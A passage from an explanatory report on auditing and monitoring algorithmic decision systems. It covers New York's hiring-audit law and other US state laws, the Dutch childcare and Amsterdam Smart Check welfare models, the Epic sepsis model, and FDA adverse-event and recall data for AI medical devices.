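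Pooling gives the auditor more applicants to analyse, but the employers may be hiring for quite different jobs, and the department does not require a comparison within each employer. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the tool slightly favoured women at both employers, yet a pooled audit would report an impact ratio of 0.54 for them. A good overall ratio can also hide large gaps at single positions, as it did at pymetrics, so an employer that posted the pooled figure would not learn whether its own vacancies had such gaps.

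### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues studied how employers had responded to the law by asking 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The sample was 391 employers drawn at random from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job platforms. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

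The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have posted the report somewhere that the students did not find. Other employers may be violating the law because they have never heard of it, are using the tool while they look for an auditor, or received a bad result and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and so can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it has failed to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

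The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers use a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 reports would mean 90 percent compliance, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent. Even the 18 may include employers that had no duty to publish, since one attached a disclaimer saying its tool fell outside the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used covered tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York.

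The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, and pooling may have hidden some of the gaps, but employers also have a strong reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio of 0.7 can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

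### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. The violations are only potential because a missing report is a breach only if the company used a tool that the law covers.

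The department had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This approach works poorly because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and applicants who never received a notice will rarely know either. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints to the department.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active reviews could uncover employers that ignore the law, but they would not add age to the audits or set a limit on the ratios. The city does not appear to have amended the law. *Local Law 25 of 2026* only orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring.

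### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and the attorney general then agreed not to enforce it while a replacement was on the way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

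The new law covers tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or certain other services. The tool's output has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, so an employer could not avoid the law by giving the score only half the weight. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and how to monitor it. They must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update likely to materially change the tool's output or performance. New York's law does not require such notice. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for three years, and the developer's must include version numbers and lists of changes.

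Deployers must tell applicants in advance that they use such a tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must explain what part it played and how the applicant can find out its name, version and developer. Two people could then discover that the same version had rejected them both, or one person could discover that it had rejected her at several companies. Applicants can also ask for a human review, but the employer must provide one only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

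Yet Colorado does not require anyone to compare selection rates. A developer must announce a major update but need not test whether it widened the gap in selection rates between men and women. The replacement law dropped the impact assessments and a duty to report discrimination risks within 90 days, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

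California relies on its existing discrimination law. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, clarify that an employer may break that law if an automated system harms applicants because of characteristics such as sex, race or disability. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, list anti-bias testing among the requirements. But the Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the rules as explaining how existing law applies to AI. Testing therefore seems to matter mainly as evidence in a discrimination case, and California seems to have no equivalent of New York's yearly published audit. Illinois has also prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people when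 they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

California's record-keeping rule may be its most useful for detecting slow or rare harms. Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) reports that employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years. The EU AI Act's minimum for logs is six months, so employers under California's rule could trace far more of the people affected by an error discovered late.

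## Two Dutch welfare fraud systems

A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply to another employer, but welfare claimants are subject to whatever system their government uses. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model for years before outsiders learned that it took nationality into account. Amsterdam later built a model that it hoped would be fair, tested it at length and abandoned it after a pilot of a few months.

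### The childcare risk model

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays this allowance in advance, usually before checking the claim, and recovers any excess later. This makes fraud easy. The authority was already under political pressure to be stricter, and it concentrated even more on finding fraud after a criminal group collected benefits in the names of people the group had brought over from Bulgaria.

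From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check by hand. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Every month, staff received the 100 claims with the highest scores, but they could not see which indicators had raised the score. A high score could delay the payment, and the parents usually had to send in evidence.

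One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, although the tax authority said this alone could never make a score high. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, which partly determines a foreigner's right to the allowance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was discriminatory and that a less intrusive method would have been possible.

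The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict mistakes. Until then, a test that measured only the model's accuracy would have supported keeping the indicator.

### From a missing receipt to a ruinous debt

Most of the harm came from what happened after a family had attracted suspicion. Parents pay the part of the childcare bill that the allowance does not cover. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the whole allowance for the year. A family that received €12,000 a year and could not account for €300 of its own contribution could owe the full €12,000. Since checks often came long after payment, the family might have made the same mistake for three years by then and owe €36,000. The authority also denied the usual repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross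 negligence.

The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had already called the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed the government, the legislature and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later. According to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants.

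The model probably accounts for only a minority of these cases. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected about 7,200 in six years. The tax authority also said it aimed to check every claim with a score above 0.8, which may have been more than 100 a month. The nationality indicator explains even fewer cases, because the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. Other indicators could still have disadvantaged migrants' children indirectly.

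Staff also suspected families of fraud without using the model. A special team looked for organised fraud, mostly at childcare organisations, and used applicants' nationality in its searches. In two investigations, staff requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this discriminatory as well. Switching off the model would not have changed the team's methods or the repayment rule. With a milder repayment rule, most wrongly selected parents would only have had to do some paperwork and wait longer for a payment.

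### Why the pattern took years to emerge

Each family knew only its own case. When parents went to court, the judge had to decide whether they had proved their payments, and the way the tax authority had selected them hardly mattered to that decision. Even the official handling the claim did not know why the model had selected it.

People who dealt with many families were the first to notice a pattern. Nextens, a Dutch publisher of tax news, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A daycare centre in Almere raised the alarm after the authority stopped the allowance for half the parents it served, almost all of them of foreign origin.

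A pattern that strong takes very few cases to detect. If a centre has 20 families, ten of them of foreign origin, and ten families chosen at random lose the allowance, they will be exactly the ten of foreign origin about once in 185,000 times. Detecting the one-point gap in the hiring example takes thousands of applicants, but here a single centre's records could be enough if somebody looked at them together.

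The data protection authority received tips in April and July 2017. That summer, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the tax authority's director of benefits admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. The data protection authority's chair later said the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

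The tax authority said that the model had used nationality since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so investigators could confirm the use of nationality only from that date. They finished in July 2020, more than three years after the first tip. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, accepted their conclusions and told parliament that the data protection authority had decided on November 25, 2021, to impose a penalty. By then, the model had not used nationality for three years. Nextens gives the penalty as €2.75 million.

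### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare scandal became national news. In the existing process, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening and flag fewer applications, a larger share of which would contain errors. In the AI Act's terms, the city would have been both provider and deployer.

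The city gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the main findings stayed the same.

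The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each item contributes to a score, information that the childcare model's users could not see.

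The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in how the city had chosen and judged those cases. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. The training cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants.

An advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates wanted the city to stop. In March 2022, it argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, and continued.

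### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
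| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but on the last one the model looks biased against Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to measure the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Even with a perfect result on that measure, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would have been more likely to be flagged for one than Dutch applicants in the same position. The figures imply that investigators considered about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, and about 60 percent of the non-Dutch. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37 percent of such non-Dutch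 applicants. And if past investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the 60 percent figure would overstate how many of them were worth investigating.

The law doesn't settle which measure to use. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such statistical methods match the legal test for discrimination. A Dutch technical agreement now in development is meant to describe test methods for profiling algorithms.

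### Reweighting the model

The city tried the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch people were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

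The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city might have assumed the existing process was neutral.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

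Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing the totals for migrants could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

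The city also seems to have tested the correction partly on the same year of applications in which the problem had been found. New applications would have been a better test, because a correction can fit the peculiarities of one group of people and fail on the next. Before the pilot, the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, nevertheless described the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

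### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, starting in April or June and ending in July or August (accounts differ). This time, a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

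The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The available sources do not explain the contradiction, and a weakness of the pilot makes it hard to resolve. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworker results from the same period for comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed the same applications. The Algorithm Register may explain this difference, because it describes an employee checking the applications that the model had flagged, which is not an independent comparison because the employee already knew about the flag.

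Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

No sample can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so the decision depended on how much uncertainty the city would tolerate. The city seems not to have settled this beforehand. In an October 2023 reply to its audit office, it accepted a recommendation to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to aim for (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It planned that discussion for the first half of 2024, after the pilot.

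Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has pointed out that going back to them was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### What 1,600 applications can show

The rise in investigations is the pilot's firmest result, because measuring it only requires counting flags. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would be consistent with the unrepresentative training data. Suppose a model correctly flags 70 percent of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 26 percent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need investigation, it flags 480, and 73 percent of the flags are right. If only 7 percent need it, the same model flags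 291, and 17 percent of the flags are right. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but the change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. A fair model would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, the ratio would be the same, but that probability would fall to about 3 percent. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the model was biased.

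With the lower rates, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times the size of the pilot, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for about twelve more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 8,000 applications, which might have been enough. It would also have exposed several thousand more people to a model that the city already had reason to distrust.

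The applicants, or the people judging them, may also have changed since 2021. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more often the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often earlier. That could be a coincidence, but it could also mean that something in some applications from women and Dutch nationals leads both people and software to flag them. To find out, the city would have needed caseworkers to judge the same applications without seeing the model's result.

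The pilot showed that passing a bias test on one year's applicants did not guarantee a similar result on the next group. Its evidence that the model discriminated against women was much weaker.

### Testing in stages

The table sets out a phased evaluation, similar to a drug trial, for a welfare model like Smart Check. The stopping limits are illustrative, and an agency would have to choose its own before seeing the results.

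| Stage | Question it answers | Harm it can still miss | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | Does the model find known errors, at similar rates for different groups? | Bias in the old judgements themselves | One group's rate of wrong flags is clearly more than 20% above another's |
| Silent running, where the model scores new applications but staff don't see the scores | Does it work on current applicants, and better than staff? | Staff trusting the scores too much; applicants changing their behaviour | It flags more people than staff do without finding more errors |
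| Limited pilot with a comparison group | What happens to people when staff act on the scores? | Rare errors, small gaps, debts that appear later | It causes one grave error, or wrong investigations are clearly more common than in the comparison group |
| Staggered rollout | Does the result hold in other offices? | Slow harms, and harms spread over several agencies | The data can't rule out a rise in wrong investigations of more than two percentage points |
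| Continued monitoring | Has the model, the law or the population changed? | Harms that nobody records | A gap between groups stays above the agreed limit |

Amsterdam's test on the 2021–22 applications was much like silent running, since a wrong flag had no consequences. If the city had then run the reweighted model silently on new applications, the excess of flags would probably have become obvious within weeks. Finding the bias would have taken longer, because specialists would have had to investigate applications without knowing whether the model had flagged them.

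They would also have had to include some applicants whom neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged. Otherwise the city could not tell how many errors both had missed, and if it later retrained the model only on investigated cases, the model would learn mostly about the kinds of people already flagged. A small random sample of all applicants avoids both problems, although it means investigating some people without any grounds for suspicion.

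For the pilot, the city could have randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers. A change in the economy or the application form would then have affected both groups alike.

In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Eindhoven university's magazine Cursor, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's experience partly supports her claim, since the pilot gave a different result from the earlier tests. But those tests had caught the first model's bias against foreigners before it affected anyone.

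The advisory council's main objection was that it is wrong to screen every applicant to find a few percent of irregular claims. Phased evaluation can't resolve this objection, which would apply even to a model with no measurable bias. A better pilot would not satisfy Amnesty International either, because it opposes any use of AI by public bodies for such decisions. An agency should therefore decide whether the purpose is acceptable before the first stage. Amsterdam's council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years.

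### Forty offices in four waves

Suppose a national welfare agency has 40 offices, each with 100 applications a month. A new model has passed its pilot, and the agency introduces it in ten more offices every three months, in random order.

| Offices | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Staff | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Wave 2 | Staff | Staff | Model | Model | Model |
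| Wave 3 | Staff | Staff | Staff | Model | Model |
| Wave 4 | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | Model |

In the first three months, every office needlessly investigates 5 percent of applicants. In the next three, the rate rises to 7.5 percent in the ten offices with the model. It also rises to 6 percent in the thirty offices still waiting for the model, because a new application form confuses people. Comparing the ten offices before and after they received the model would attribute their whole increase of 2.5 percentage points to it. Subtracting the one-point rise in the waiting offices gives an estimated effect of 1.5 points.

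The ten offices handled 3,000 applications with the model, so the extra 1.5 percentage points mean about 45 needless investigations. If all 40 offices had switched at once, there would have been about 180, and the agency could not have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the new form.

The estimate is still uncertain. If all applications were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 2.9 points. But applications to the same office are not independent, because a new manager or a local factory closure can affect many of them at once. If 3,000 applications carry only as much information as 750 independent ones, the interval is twice as wide and includes zero. The agency's rule was to continue only if the data ruled out a rise of more than two points. Both intervals include rises above two points, so the agency has to delay wave 2.

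The agency can then return the ten offices to the old process or keep the model there to collect more data. It should choose in advance, because an official who has already announced a national launch date will find it hard to decide impartially later. It should also allow for the higher risk of a false alarm that comes from checking the results before each wave.

It is harder to measure whether the model treats women worse than men, because the analyst has to estimate its effect separately for each sex, from half as many applications, and then compare the results. This doubles the margin of error again. The analyst might learn from the first wave that needless investigations had become more common overall long before learning whether women or men faced most of them.

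If the agency completes all four waves, staff and the model will each have screened 30,000 applications over the fifteen months. After that, the agency will have no comparison group unless it keeps assigning a small random share of applications to staff.

Fifteen months is also too short to observe debts like those in the childcare scandal, which could arise years after the first payment. But the offices started on different dates, so if the model causes debts that take two years to appear, they should start to rise in the first ten offices nine months before they rise in the last ten. The agency will notice this pattern only if it has recorded when each office switched and continues to follow the applicants.

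## AI in hospitals and medical devices

Hundreds of US hospitals already had a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when a large outside test in 2021 showed how often it was wrong. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare model for years before using it for a few months.

### The Epic sepsis model

A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly, but doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis until later. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

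Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. This means the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

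At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged patients in 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of these sepsis patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

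In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why the two AUCs differ. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well partly by picking up what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

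Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC summarises performance at every possible threshold.

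Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not use Epic's figures or Michigan's to predict how well the model would perform there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

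### When treatment changes the outcome

A hospital can check a model that predicts patient outcomes after release by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. But doctors act on the alerts, and their treatment may prevent the predicted outcome, so a correct alert can look like a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain if doctors treated everyone flagged.

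| | No extra treatment | Treatment prevents half the cases | Treatment prevents nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of deteriorating patients the model flagged | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model is the same in all three columns. It looks worst in the last column, where it does the most good, so a hospital that relied on these figures might switch it off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows the same effect in simulations with a published model.

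Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis in hospital records by looking for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for infection). If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a patient who turns out not to need them, researchers may count the patient as a case of sepsis that the model predicted correctly.

A harmful model can appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now limits the therapy to those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts longer survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

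In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long, while the other group's survival is unchanged. Twenty more people have died, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because it now separates survivors from non-survivors better.

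Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after its introduction, using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Keeping that match is therefore an odd goal for a model meant to change outcomes. To interpret a rise or fall in AUC, a monitor has to know how doctors treated such patients before the model was introduced.

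When doctors act on an alert, they can prevent the outcome it predicted, which makes the model's accuracy hard to measure. One remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy among them, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Counting deaths avoids the measurement problem, although deaths also depend on the season, other changes in care and whether doctors trust the model.

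Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them to the count of correct alerts. In the table's middle column, 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated and treatment prevented deterioration in another 20, so the corrected share of correct alerts is (20 + 20)/100, or 40 percent. In their simulations, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of correct alerts was off by about 65 percent, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

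The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also requires a single prediction per patient, so in its current form it would not work for the Epic model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

### Adverse event reports at FDA

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a new trial on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three devices had studies of patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.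 Much of the safety evidence for these devices therefore has to come from their use after release.

FDA collects reports of harm in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, and health professionals can report voluntarily.

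Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the database's reports on AI devices. They matched devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 with FDA's list of AI devices and found 943 reports for a set of 823 devices. Manufacturers had classified 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with a smartphone app account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of reports, but the four most reported product types in their table make up 82 percent. The two products may be no worse than the rest, since their manufacturers may report more conscientiously. Nobody can compare failure rates without a denominator.

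The classifications are also unreliable. Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but neither family's account linked the death to the device. Another manufacturer reported an injury after its software for analysing heart scans had apparently missed a patient's heart disease, but later found that one of its analysts had made the mistake. Many glucose meter "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

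A device with few reports can still have serious problems. One platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32 percent lacked the date, compared with 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general. An investigator needs these details to check whether a model fails at certain hospitals or began failing after a particular update.

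### Why the form misses bad predictions

Regulators designed this reporting system around physical devices such as stents and hip implants. When an implant breaks, a surgeon can see the broken part and describe what happened to one patient, but an AI system's wrong prediction may leave nothing comparable to report.

Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high, but no individual report would reveal the error.

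Detecting unequal error rates between groups of patients also requires a comparison. Suppose a skin cancer model reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and therefore raises more false alarms for pale patients. Each patient with a false alarm gets a biopsy, which shows that the mole is benign. The pattern appears only when someone compares the model's results for patients with different skin tones but medically similar moles.

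Gradual decline is even harder to report because it doesn't happen on a specific date. If a hospital starts treating older patients and its model becomes less accurate, no part has failed, and doctors may be unable to trace any particular patient's injury to the change. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without telling the manufacturer. The EU's trend reporting for medical devices would help if recorded malfunctions increased, but nobody records malfunctions in these cases.

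Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about major changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. They also support labels that describe the people on whom a company trained and tested its model. From such a label, a hospital in California could learn that the company tested the model only on middle-aged white men in New York, but not how well the model works in California.

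### What recalls add

A recall shows that someone considered a problem serious enough to act on. It often means correcting a device in place, for example with a software update, rather than removing it.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and lost or delayed functions caused 44. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

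The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. This fits the idea that better tests before release would have caught some of the faults. But the devices may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and a company may have validated a device without publishing the result.

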